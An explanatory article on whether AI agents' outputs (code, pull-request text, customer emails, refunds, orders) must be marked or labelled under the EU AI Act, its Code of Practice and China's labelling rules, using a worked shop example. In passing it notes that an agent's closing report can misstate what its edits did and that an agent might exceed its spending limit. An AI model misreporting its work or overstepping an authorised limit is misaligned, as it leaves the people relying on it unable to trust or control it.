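# What counts as AI-generated when agents write code, emails and transactions

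## What labelling laws regulate and what an agent produces

AI labelling laws require companies to disclose that an AI system made or altered a piece of content. China, the European Union and some US states have such laws. Lawmakers mostly had fabricated pictures, cloned voices, fake video and machine-written text in mind. These are usually called synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or materially altered, though each law defines the scope differently. China's labelling measures are paired with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds providers, among others. A provider is whoever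 develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers with systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

An AI agent pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a code editor, a mail account or a payment service. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that an agent counts as an AI system because it contains at least a general-purpose model and usually has some kind of interface. On this view, EU law on AI systems can apply to agents.

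Labelling laws depend on whether content is AI-generated, but an agent produces text that people read, code that computers run, and acts such as refunds and orders. The boundary is unsettled even for ordinary media. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice on marking and labelling does not resolve every question about thresholds. Agents add a further difficulty because people want to know something other than the AI origin of some of their outputs. A shopkeeper who finds an unexplained refund in the accounts, for example, wants to know who allowed it.

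### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent into four layers. The model is the trained network that produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which holds the instructions and guardrails and passes requests back and forth. The tools are the functions the agent can call, and the environment is the systems and data those tools can reach.

An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. For a refund, the call might hold little more than an order number and an amount. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another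 call.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, states that the agent's output "is not limited to the assistant message", because tool calls can change files on the user's machine. This is the most important point for labelling. Often the main output is the code, and the closing message only reports that the work is complete. That report is separate from the edit and can be wrong.

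Everything an agent does, including the refund, therefore passes through generated text at some point. Read literally, "AI-generated" would cover every agent action, meaning anything an agent does through a tool, and would not distinguish between an agent's outputs. The outputs differ in whether the text goes next to a reader, a computer that executes it, or a payment service. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make a roughly similar distinction between content that people perceive and steps such as web requests.

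Software can keep a log of the whole loop. BestHub's *From Harness Design to Managed Agents* describes the log in Anthropic's Managed Agents as append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed or removed, and as stored outside the harness. A complete log of this kind would contain the instructions, every call, every result and the final message.

People see far less than an agent produces. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of their actions, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many enterprise products, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. Some of those products start when an email arrives or a database entry changes and then run without human involvement, so nobody may be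 watching.

Outsiders are worse placed than users to tell when an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, and only three supported watermarks in generated media. Six sent web requests that resembled those of an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from. These counts are based on what developers had published, not on tests of how the agents behave, and they predate the EU duties, so practice may well have improved since. Still, they suggest that by default the recipient of an agent's email sees only the email, while whoever runs the agent keeps any log.

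### Three questions that people confuse

Content marking shows whether something, such as a picture, paragraph or file, was made by AI, using a label that people can see or a signal that software can read. The European Commission states that the EU marking duty concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A provider can add the name of its AI system and a timestamp, but these do not identify the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

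Interaction disclosure tells a person that they are dealing with an AI system, whatever content the system produces. It answers the question *Is an AI dealing with me?*, which is about the other party. The answer can easily differ from the answer about the text's origin. An employee can paste a machine-written paragraph into her own email, so that the customer reads AI text from a human correspondent. An agent can also send a paragraph that a lawyer wrote years ago. A hidden watermark doesn't help someone in the middle of a conversation, because they cannot perceive it, and a chatbot's opening notice is not included when somebody copies a sentence out of the chat.

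*Who authorised this act?* is a question of attribution, which connects an act to the person who must answer for it. The rules come mostly from contract, agency and payment law, and the evidence comes from logs and from delegation credentials, which are signed grants that state what an agent may do. The Commission touches on this question in its guidelines, where it expects an agent to disclose the person it is acting for as well as its artificial nature. That helps the other party, but a name in an email doesn't prove that the principal allowed a particular purchase. An agent that has exceeded its spending limit could give the same name, and so could a fraudster's agent.

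The duties also fall on different parties. Under Article 50, the provider must build in the machine-readable marks and the interaction disclosure. The deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal purposes, must add the visible labels. Several of these duties can apply to one agent at once. A shop that buys an agent with an excellent watermark has addressed the question of origin but still has to deal with the other two.

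### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear without tools. It is called an explicit label in Chinese law and a manifest disclosure in California law. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) specifies an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI", or a short spoken disclaimer for audio-only content. A machine-readable mark is a software-readable signal in or attached to content. It is called an implicit label in China and a latent disclosure in California.

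Signed metadata is the simplest such mark to understand. The provider records in the file that AI generated or altered the content, then adds a digital signature so that later tampering can be detected. China's standard has fields for a provider code, a content identifier and the time of generation. Metadata has to be stored in a file that supports it, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file. Plain text, such as the characters in a chat window, has nowhere to store it, and copying words out of a document leaves the metadata behind.

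Fingerprints and logs do not alter the content and rely on the provider's own records. A fingerprint is a condensed description of a picture or recording that still matches after moderate alteration. A log is a verbatim copy of the output, usually text, against which the provider can check a submitted passage. Bontcheva and colleagues confine this kind of log to output data, so it would show that a system wrote a given email but not which tool calls the system made around it. People who work with agents could confuse it with the event log of an agent's run, which is a different record with a different purpose.

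A watermark is embedded in the content itself, and a text watermark needs a long enough passage to be detectable. Models write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In one common method, before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a favoured and an unfavoured group and makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured one. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens and check whether there are more than chance would explain.

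Suppose the two parts are equal halves, so that ordinary writing contains about 50% favoured tokens, and suppose watermarked writing contains 65%. For a text of *T* tokens with *g* favoured ones, the detector can compute

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2),

which measures the surplus against the normal random scatter. A 40-token text would have 26 favoured tokens where chance predicts 20, and *z* is about 1.9. Unmarked text of that length reaches such a count about four times in a hundred, so a detector set to catch it would also flag about 4% of short human messages. A 200-token text would have 130 where chance predicts 100. Now *z* is about 4.2, and luck produces that well under once in 10,000 texts. The surplus grows in step with the length, while the scatter grows only with its square root.

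All real systems face this problem, though they differ in the details. Bontcheva and colleagues put the practical minimum for watermarking at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and class anything shorter as "very short text". They expect the minimum to fall as methods improve, and they accept that a watermark is less reliable in text somewhat above it than in a very long document. Program code is even harder to watermark, because often only one token will work and the watermarking software can't influence the model's choice.

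### A shop and its agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent for its website and customer service. The shop is both principal and deployer, and the company that sells it the agent is the provider. The shop allows the agent to spend up to 200 euros. In a day, the agent produces the following.

| Output | Where it goes | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 changed lines of code, including comments | The shop's code repository | Developers, if they review it |
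| A 300-token pull-request description | The page where developers review the change | Developers |
| A 120-token email | Straight to a customer | The customer |
| A 350-token email draft | An employee, who rewrites two sentences and sends it | The employee, then the recipient |
| A refund of 85 euros | The payment service | Perhaps nobody, until the customer checks a bank statement |
| An order for a 40-euro replacement | The seller's ordering system | Perhaps nobody |

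A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared body of code. Reviewers read its description, which is plain prose, to learn what the changes do. The comments are also English sentences, but they sit inside the program, and the computer skips them. The customer's email is shorter than the 200-token minimum. The pull-request description and the draft are long enough, but the draft is no longer entirely in the agent's words when it is sent.

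Both emails are actions as well as texts. If the 120-token message promises the customer something, the shop may have to ask whether the agent was authorised to promise it, which a watermark would not show. The refund and the order are also actions, but they contain almost no text. Together they total 125 euros, which is within the 200-euro limit, but neither the customer nor the seller can see that a limit exists. The seller receives an order that looks like any other. The limit is recorded in the shop's own settings and perhaps in the agent's log.

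## Deciding whether an output must be marked under the EU AI Act

In the EU, the duty to mark the output of the shop's agent comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act. A provider whose AI system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The provider must do this as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article exempts tools that assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the deployer's input, and systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. It does not mention agents, source code or purchases.

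The detail on agents and code comes from the official Guidelines. Their text of 20 July 2026 is the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The Guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only once formally adopted, after all language versions exist. The web page that hosts them, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and is marked as updated on 5 November 2026. It offers them in 23 of the 24 official languages, all but Romanian, and gives no Official Journal reference. It is therefore safest to cite paragraphs from the July text, using its number,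 C(2026) 5054.

### The test in order

In the July text, the European Commission sets out cumulative conditions for the marking duty, followed by a series of carve-outs. A provider can work through them as five questions:

1. Does the output come from an AI system?
2. Did the system generate or manipulate the content?
3. Is the content text, an image, audio or video?
4. Can people perceive it, and is it meant for them?
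5. Does an exclusion or exception apply?

The provider must mark the output if the answer is yes to the first four and no to the last.

It is usually easy to tell whether an output comes from an AI system. An agent counts as an AI system, but much of what a shop sends comes from ordinary software. An order confirmation that inserts a name and a price into a template involves no AI, and neither does a traditional out-of-office reply.

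The European Commission does not treat output as generated if the system merely reproduces existing content, selects and arranges it, or records or passes on data unaltered. If an agent answers a complaint by attaching a returns policy that a lawyer wrote, it has generated only the covering sentence. For internal analysis, the marking duty covers summarising but not extracting and structuring data. An agent that copies the order numbers from fifty complaints into a spreadsheet has therefore produced no synthetic content, but one that condenses the complaints into a paragraph has. Text that a person and an agent wrote together can still count as AI-generated.

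The list of four media is exhaustive, but the definition of text is broad and includes sequences of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret for their meaning. Source code fits that definition, since developers read it every day. Code therefore passes this stage and is removed only later, by a specific exclusion for code.

### Why a refund call needs no mark

Under paragraph 63 of the European Commission's Guidelines, if an agent's action results in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark that result. The Commission excludes actions that include no AI-generated content, and gives as examples intermediate steps such as reasoning and chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before reaching an answer. It also excludes AI-generated actions that people are not supposed to perceive directly, such as a web request or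 a browser action.

This solves the problem that everything an agent does passes through generated text. The tool call behind the 85-euro refund goes to a payment service, so the provider can leave it unmarked. If the agent then writes to the customer about the refund, that message is text for a person, and the provider must apply the test to it separately.

According to paragraph 67, the duty exists so that people can tell AI content from other content, which is supposed to limit deception and manipulation and protect trust in information. The duty doesn't cover content that is unrelated to this aim and that people either cannot perceive or are not meant to interpret, verify or act on. A web request clearly falls outside the duty, because nobody forms a belief about the world by reading one. A website owner may still want to know whether a visitor is an agent, but marks on content don't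 show that.

The argument from perception does not exclude code from the marking requirement, because developers perceive, interpret and verify code whenever they review a change. The argument from purpose is better, since the public is unlikely to be misled when a model writes a sorting function. There are other reasons to want to know where code came from, such as security, but Article 50(2) was not written for those.

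### What the Guidelines exclude

The exclusion for source code in paragraph 68 covers anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The European Commission adds database queries, configuration files, schemas and software libraries. It says that comments written in ordinary language, and other contextual information, "may" be excluded too if they are integral to the code. In its shorter list of questions and answers, the Commission simply names source code and machine-to-machine output as out of scope.

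*Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, had instead called software code a specific type of AI-generated text and asked for feasible ways to mark it. According to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*, the draft also left open how to treat short text and agentic AI. The Act itself has no exception for code, so a court that took "text" literally could still decide that code must be marked. Even then, the practical effect might be small, because the Act requires only what is technically feasible and code has little room for a watermark.

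The examples given for the exclusion for short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters are narrow: single words, image captions, alternative text for pictures and interface labels. An amount on a bank statement would easily fit the exclusion, but an email of several sentences would not.

The marking duty does not cover output that systems exchange only with each other and process automatically, without exposing people to it. The European Commission gives agent-to-agent communication as an example. Two agents could therefore negotiate a delivery date in English without marking their messages.

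Closed-loop output is material that stays inside an industrial or product development process, such as the making of a film, a game or an advertisement. The provider has to mark only the final output. If an agent produces twenty versions of an advertisement and a shop publishes one, the provider does not have to mark the other nineteen.

Paragraph 87 adds an exemption for business-to-business and industrial applications, on grounds of proportionality. It is not open to systems that face the public or consumers, and all of these conditions must hold:

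- The output is strictly technical, for example an engineering design, technical instructions or internal documentation.
- Only a limited, pre-defined number of people are meant to see it, all of them acting professionally within the organisation of the provider and the deployer.
- Nobody intends to share it outside the company or make it usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as role-based access prevent foreseeable misuse.

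The conditions leave out a lot of office work, such as internal marketing memos, which are not technical, and repair manuals, which are technical but meant for customers. The provider also has to design the marking before knowing how each buyer will use the product. A company that sells the same coding agent to hobbyists and banks can hardly call it a business-to-business application, even if a particular bank tightly restricts access to its repository.

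The European Commission accepts that a provider may leave real-time content unmarked if marking is not technically feasible, people know that the content is AI-generated, and nobody records, stores or passes it on. Its examples are video games and virtual reality. An agent that speaks to a supplier by telephone produces synthetic audio and could perhaps qualify for the same exemption, but not if the shop records its calls.

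### What the Code of Practice asks for

Once an output falls under Article 50(2), the provider has to decide how to mark it. The Code of Practice gives the most concrete guidance. Bontcheva and colleagues drafted it as independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply.

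The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, marking is effective if people can tell AI-generated content from other content, reliable if it is accurate under normal conditions, robust if it stays accurate after ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperable if marks and detectors work across different companies' systems. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, observes that no current technique meets all four requirements. The Code therefore calls for at least two layers of marking where one is not enough.

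Free-form text is an exception because it cannot carry metadata. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's account of the final Code, signatories must watermark such text only if it exceeds the 200-token minimum.

| Kind of text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a container, such as a PDF | Yes | Yes |
| Free-form text over 200 tokens | No | Yes |
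| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |

It is less clear whether a very short text must be marked when it is saved in a container such as a PDF. A 90-token notice is too short for a dependable watermark, but the PDF can still hold metadata, so it seems reasonable to expect metadata there.

The metadata needs a timestamp, where the system can tell the time, as well as the signed statement about AI origin. IPTC concludes that only C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance data, currently meets the criteria, although the Code does not name it. Signatories also commit to preserving metadata marks in material fed into their systems, as far as technically feasible, and to prohibiting users in their terms from deliberately removing marks. They do not have to keep a history of the content, and the European Commission says explicitly that Article 50(2) does not require a full provenance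 chain. A correctly marked document may therefore carry no information about the steps that produced it.

As well as marking its output, the provider must offer a way to check content, in principle free of charge. Freshfields notes that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. At present, someone who suspects a paragraph is AI-generated has to try one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance through a common interface that sends a query to the right detector.

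According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code reserves less reliable detection methods for specialists, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. A customer who receives a long, properly watermarked email may therefore be unable to check it herself. This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, in which the European Commission expects providers to make detection available to the people who may be exposed to the content. The restriction is reasonable in one respect, because statistical detectors sometimes flag human writing and an untrained user could take the result as proof. But it means that text watermarks will help investigators much more than ordinary recipients.

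A provider that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the Code (a gap analysis), and warns of more requests for information. The 200-token threshold is not in the Act, so a provider that relies on it without signing the Code would have to make its own case that the threshold reflects the state of the art.

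### The shop's code, pull request and emails

The 140 changed lines of code do not need to be marked. An AI system generated them, and they count as text under the broad definition, but the source-code exclusion applies. It also covers the comments if they are an integral part of the code, as an explanation of a function clearly is.

The pull-request description is prose that developers read, interpret and act on, and the program runs just as well without it. At 300 tokens, it exceeds the Code's length threshold, so a provider that has signed the Code should watermark it. If the repository is private and only the shop's own staff review changes, the shop might claim the business-to-business exemption, because the description is technical, its readers are known and nothing leaves the company. But that exemption excludes consumer-facing systems, and this agent also writes to the shop's customers,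 so the exemption may not apply. If the repository is public, it does not apply in any case.

The 120-token email to the customer falls under Article 50(2) because the customer perceives it and, at around 90 words, it is much too long to count as a short sequence of letters. But the Code does not require a watermark for it, and a provider that follows the Code can send it with no machine-readable mark. The customer then has to rely on the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

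An email arguably falls outside the Code's exception for free-form text. The exception rests on text being unable to carry metadata, but an email has headers and often an HTML body, which can hold signed metadata. The provider would then have to include it even in a two-line message. Recipients see the email as plain words, and metadata in a header is easily lost when someone forwards or copies the message, but the email can carry it at least as far as the first recipient. A cautious provider would add the metadata, since doing so takes little effort.

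The 350-token draft is long enough for a watermark when the agent produces it. The employee's rewriting raises the issue of mixed work. The refund and the order need no marks unless the agent types a note for the seller's staff into the order form. Such a note would normally be too short for the Code to require a watermark.

### Where the line is unclear

Web pages are the most awkward case. The European Commission counts markup languages as source code, including HTML, the language of web pages. Suppose the agent writes a 600-word buying guide as an HTML file. A browser interprets that file, and the exclusion for source code applies "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters", so on a literal reading the guide needs no mark. But the Code of Practice treats HTML files as containers for text, like PDFs and Word documents, which makes sense only if the text inside them needs marking.

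The literal reading would let a provider escape the duty by putting a pair of tags around any article. It also conflicts with the purpose in paragraph 67, since customers read the guide. Tags and scripts should probably be treated as code, and the sentences on the screen as text. This distinction could also matter for the shop's 140 lines. If they include a new returns notice for the website, the notice is not a comment on the code, and customers will read it as the shop's own words. Marking the notice may be difficult, because the shop's software may discard any metadata in the source file when it assembles the page.

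Commit messages are uncertain for a different reason. A commit message is a note that a developer or an agent saves with a set of changes to explain them. It could count as ordinary text, because the computer never executes it. But the European Commission extends the exclusion to contextual information that forms an integral part of the code, and the message could qualify because the version-control system stores it with the change. Both readings are defensible. Most commit messages are well under 200 tokens, so under the Code the dispute matters only for the long ones that some agents write.

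Documentation is harder to bring under the exclusion. A user manual or an installation guide explains a program to people who may never see its code, and the program works without it. Modern projects keep documentation in the same repository as the code, often in Markdown, a simple markup language, and update it with every change, but this doesn't change whom it is for. The business-to-business exemption may still cover internal documentation if all its conditions are met.

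Programmers commonly use tools that collect the comments in a program and publish them as a documentation website. A comment needs no mark when the agent writes it, and the publishing tool may not use AI, so AI-written prose can reach thousands of readers unmarked. A strict regulator might argue that the provider could foresee this, and that a comment written for publication was always intended for human readers. The Guidelines do not settle whether such comments need a mark.

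The summaries of reasoning that some agents show their users are another borderline case. The European Commission names reasoning and chain of thought as intermediate steps outside the duty, so a provider can rely on the plain words of paragraph 63 to leave these summaries unmarked. But users read the summaries and can copy them into a report like any other text. The purpose of the duty favours marking the summaries but not the hidden reasoning.

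People may also read messages between agents later. If the shop's agent and a supplier's agent exchange fifty messages about a discount, a manager may read them all after a dispute. The exclusion refers both to output *intended* exclusively for machines and to output that people do not perceive, and these messages meet only the first description. Intention is the more workable test, because the provider has to mark a message when the agent writes it and cannot know that a dispute will follow. This test would not protect a provider whose agent regularly writes to addresses where staff read the messages.

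### Who is liable, and from when

Only the provider is responsible for the machine-readable mark, so a shop that buys an agent is not liable under Article 50(2) if the agent's watermark is missing. But the shop becomes a provider if it builds an agent, or has one built, and puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission confirms that this includes a system developed in-house for the company's own use. The shop also becomes a provider if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The duty also applies to complete AI systems released under an open-source licence, but not to someone who publishes only a component, such as a model or a tool.

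Many companies that sell agents build them on another company's model. They may rely on the model developer's built-in marking, but they remain responsible for whether that marking meets the legal standard. Providers outside the EU are also bound if people use the output in the EU. Incidental or unforeseeable use there should not by itself bind a provider that has not put the system on the EU market.

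The maximum fine for a breach is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is whichever is *lower*. A provider with a turnover of 2 billion euros therefore risks a fine of up to 60 million euros. If the shop built its own agent and had a turnover of 4 million euros, its maximum fine would be 120,000 euros. Authorities must consider factors including the gravity and duration of the breach, and may count measures taken under the Code in the company's favour. EU institutions face fines of up to 750,000 euros.

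The marking requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Because of the transition period, a provider that launched an agent in July had until 2 December to start marking its output, while one that launched an agent in September had to do so from the first day. The European Commission does not require anyone to mark content generated before 2 August.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The European Commission assigns its AI Office systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into the very large platforms and search engines designated under EU law. An agent from a company that trains its own general-purpose model would normally go to the AI Office, while a start-up's agent built on another company's model would go to a national authority. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone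 with grounds to suspect a breach. Before 2 December they could pursue missing marks only for systems launched since August.

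## Deciding whether an output must be labelled in China

Chinese labelling law has no exclusion for source code, so the shop's 140 changed lines are harder to classify in China than in the EU. The main rules on who must label what are the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with three other authorities in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September 2025 together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, which prescribes the form of the labels. A Chinese provider is responsible for both the visible and the machine-readable label, whereas EU law leaves visible labels to the deployer.

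### Whether the definition covers code and payments

Article 3 defines AI-generated synthetic content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes "and other information" generated or synthesised with AI technology. This wording comes from Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a newsletter article that prints the Chinese beside the English. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) has "or other information". The Chinese phrase is 等信息. The character 等 usually means "and so on", but Chinese writers also use it simply to close a list, in which case the definition would cover only the five named media. The translators read the list as open, and Article 4 supports that reading. After setting label requirements for each of the five media, it adds a requirement for "other" generation services.

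Code could count as text because it is written in characters, so it may not need the definition's open-ended wording. The Measures don't define text. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of GB 45438-2025, repeats the definition in Article 3 without excluding code. Its list of services that typically need visible labels ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters information content, which includes coding agents. The CAC has also said the Measures should establish what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from, and those questions apply to software too.

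On the other side, all five named media are things that people read, watch, hear or enter, and lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The CAC's stated reasons for the Measures are false information and public confusion, so the EU argument from purpose against marking code also applies here. The standard describes where to put a label in each of the five media and on a chat screen, but it has no method for code. If a provider followed the method for text literally and put "AI生成" ("AI-generated") at the top of a program, the program would usually stop running unless the words were inside a comment.

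Structured data, such as a table or a list of order records, falls between prose and code. A sales summary that the agent writes into a spreadsheet for the shop's staff is close to ordinary text. The case for labelling is much weaker for records that one program sends to another, because they are not meant for people to read.

A payment instruction is also "information" that an agent generates with AI technology, but so is every other tool call. The labelling duties are hard to apply to payments. Article 5 requires the implicit label to be in file metadata, which it defines as descriptive information embedded in a file's header. The call behind the 85-euro refund has no file header, and no member of the public reads it. The provider can reasonably leave the refund and the 40-euro order unlabelled.

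The CAC published ten answers to reporters' questions along with the Measures, and none of them mentions code, structured data or payments. The answer on scope refers to earlier regulations and adds that special labelling rules for particular activities take precedence. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations"), criticises the Measures for overlapping responsibilities and inconsistent standards. It also notes labelling problems in specialised fields and new technical applications, and suggests that lawmakers could add exceptions. Code would be an obvious candidate for an exception.

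It is not yet settled whether AI-generated code must be labelled. The visible label is less of a concern, because it depends on a risk of public confusion, and developers who use a coding agent know what wrote the code. The implicit label doesn't depend on confusion, so a strict regulator could demand it for code files. Providers would have difficulty complying, because a source file is normally plain text without a metadata header.

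### Which companies have to label

The Measures apply to online information services already covered by China's regulations on algorithmic recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters media, including text. The standard defines a generation service provider as an organisation or individual that offers such services *to the public*, including through programmable interfaces. These interfaces let one company's software call another company's model, so lacking its own app does not exempt a provider from the rules.

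In the running example, the company that sells the agent is very probably a covered provider, since any shop can sign up for it. The shop mostly isn't, because it uses a generation service and doesn't offer one. That changes if the shop puts the agent on its website as a chat assistant under its own name, since the public then uses the service through the shop. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff also seems to fall outside the definition, whereas in the EU a company that builds an agent for its own use becomes a provider.

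Covered providers must also explain their labelling methods in the user agreement and submit labelling materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check the labelling materials. A vendor that distributes its agent as an app can therefore be subject to these checks before it has any users.

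### The visible label and the metadata

Providers must add the visible label only if their service is a type that may confuse or mislead the public under Article 17 of the deep synthesis regulation. The standard's examples include "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" services that imitate a person in generating or editing text. An agent that writes emails for a shop belongs in this group. The boundary is vague for less typical services because the rules don't clearly define confusion, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a review of the rules' first ten months for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

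Text can carry either a written label or a small superscript. A written label must contain "人工智能" ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", together with "生成" ("generated"), "合成" ("synthesised") or both. A superscript needs only the letters "AI". The provider can place either form at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, as long as it is legible. On a chat screen, a permanent notice near the text or at the edge of the window is enough. But if the service lets users download, copy or export the text, the provider must make sure the resulting file contains a visible label.

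The Measures set no minimum length like the 200-token threshold for watermarks in the EU's Code of Practice. A written notice works just as well on a two-line message, so the agent's 120-token email is not exempt in China for being short. The CAC decided not to require hidden marks within text, or watermarks in media files, because they were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The Measures only encourage watermarks.

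The implicit label in file metadata is compulsory for all AI-generated content, whether or not the content might confuse anyone. The provider writes it as a single string in a field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The string has seven parts, shown in the example below, and the full English version in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* matches the Chinese original on all seven. None of them is set aside for the time of generation, although some summaries of the standard mention a field for it.

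### Labelling the agent's email as a file

Suppose the shop has customers in China and the agent's 120-token email is saved as a PDF. The provider adds "AI生成" as a line at the start or end, or puts a superscript "AI" there. The superscript is simpler for an email in English, because the standard spells out the written label in Chinese. The provider then fills in the metadata, here with invented names and numbers:

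| Field | What it holds | Value for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) AI-generated | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service | AGENTCO |
| ProduceID | The service's unique number for this content | MAIL-0001 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generation service | Empty, or a digital signature |
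| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the service that distributes the content | AGENTCO |
| PropagateID | The distributor's unique number for this content | MAIL-0001 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the distributor | Empty |

AGENTCO appears twice because, when a provider first writes the label, the distributor's fields must repeat the producer's. Someone inspecting the file could easily conclude that the agent's vendor sent the email, although the shop did. The metadata doesn't include the shop's name, the refund or the 200-euro limit. It links the email to a generation service, but an investigator would need the agent's logs to find out who authorised the message.

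A signature is optional too. The standard gives an example of one stored in the first reserved field, but a provider that leaves the field empty still complies. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for signed metadata. If a Chinese label is unsigned, anyone with a metadata editor could change the producer's name or delete the entry without leaving a trace in the file. Unsigned labels still have legal protection, because Article 10 forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels.

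Where a provider puts the metadata depends on the file format. In August 2025, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued six practice guides, which MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists. Four cover metadata in text, image, audio and video files, one covers protecting the metadata, and one covers detection. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025), the image guide specifies where the seven fields go in formats such as JPEG and PNG. A provider that exports emails should start with the text guide, which is covered in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content* (2025).

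### Releasing content without a visible label

A shop may not want "AI生成" at the top of every customer email. Under Article 9, a provider may supply content without the visible label if all of these conditions hold:

- The user asks for it.
- The user agreement makes clear that the user takes on the labelling duty and responsibility for use.
- The provider keeps the relevant logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

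The exemption covers only the visible label, so the metadata stays in the file. The CAC adds that users must declare the content as AI-generated and label it themselves before they publish it or distribute it to the public. The shop must therefore add a label before it posts an unlabelled product description on a social platform. The Measures don't specify what counts as distribution to the public. An email to one customer about a refund arguably doesn't, in which case the shop could send it without a notice under these rules. Sending a newsletter to 20,000 subscribers without a notice would be much harder to defend.

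Providers have turned this exemption into a product feature. Qian describes three approaches within ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin. Its short-video service Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who choose output without a watermark. Dreamina, its image and video generator, gives unmarked output only to paying customers. Seedance 2.0, which serves customers abroad, leaves out the visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

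### How platforms sort content

When someone posts content on a platform, the platform must check it and put a notice beside it. The three cases in Article 6 correspond to the three values of the metadata's first field.

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells the public | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
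| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

The platform also writes its own name and content number into the metadata. A file may hold only one implicit label, and that label has one field for a distributor, so a file shared across several platforms will probably list only the latest platform.

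Somewhat surprisingly, a platform states that content is AI-generated when it finds unsigned metadata, which is easy to edit, but says only that it "may be" when the user declares it. If a customer posts a screenshot of the shop's email, the screenshot loses the PDF's metadata but still shows "AI生成". Unless the customer declares it, the platform can label the picture only as suspected AI content.

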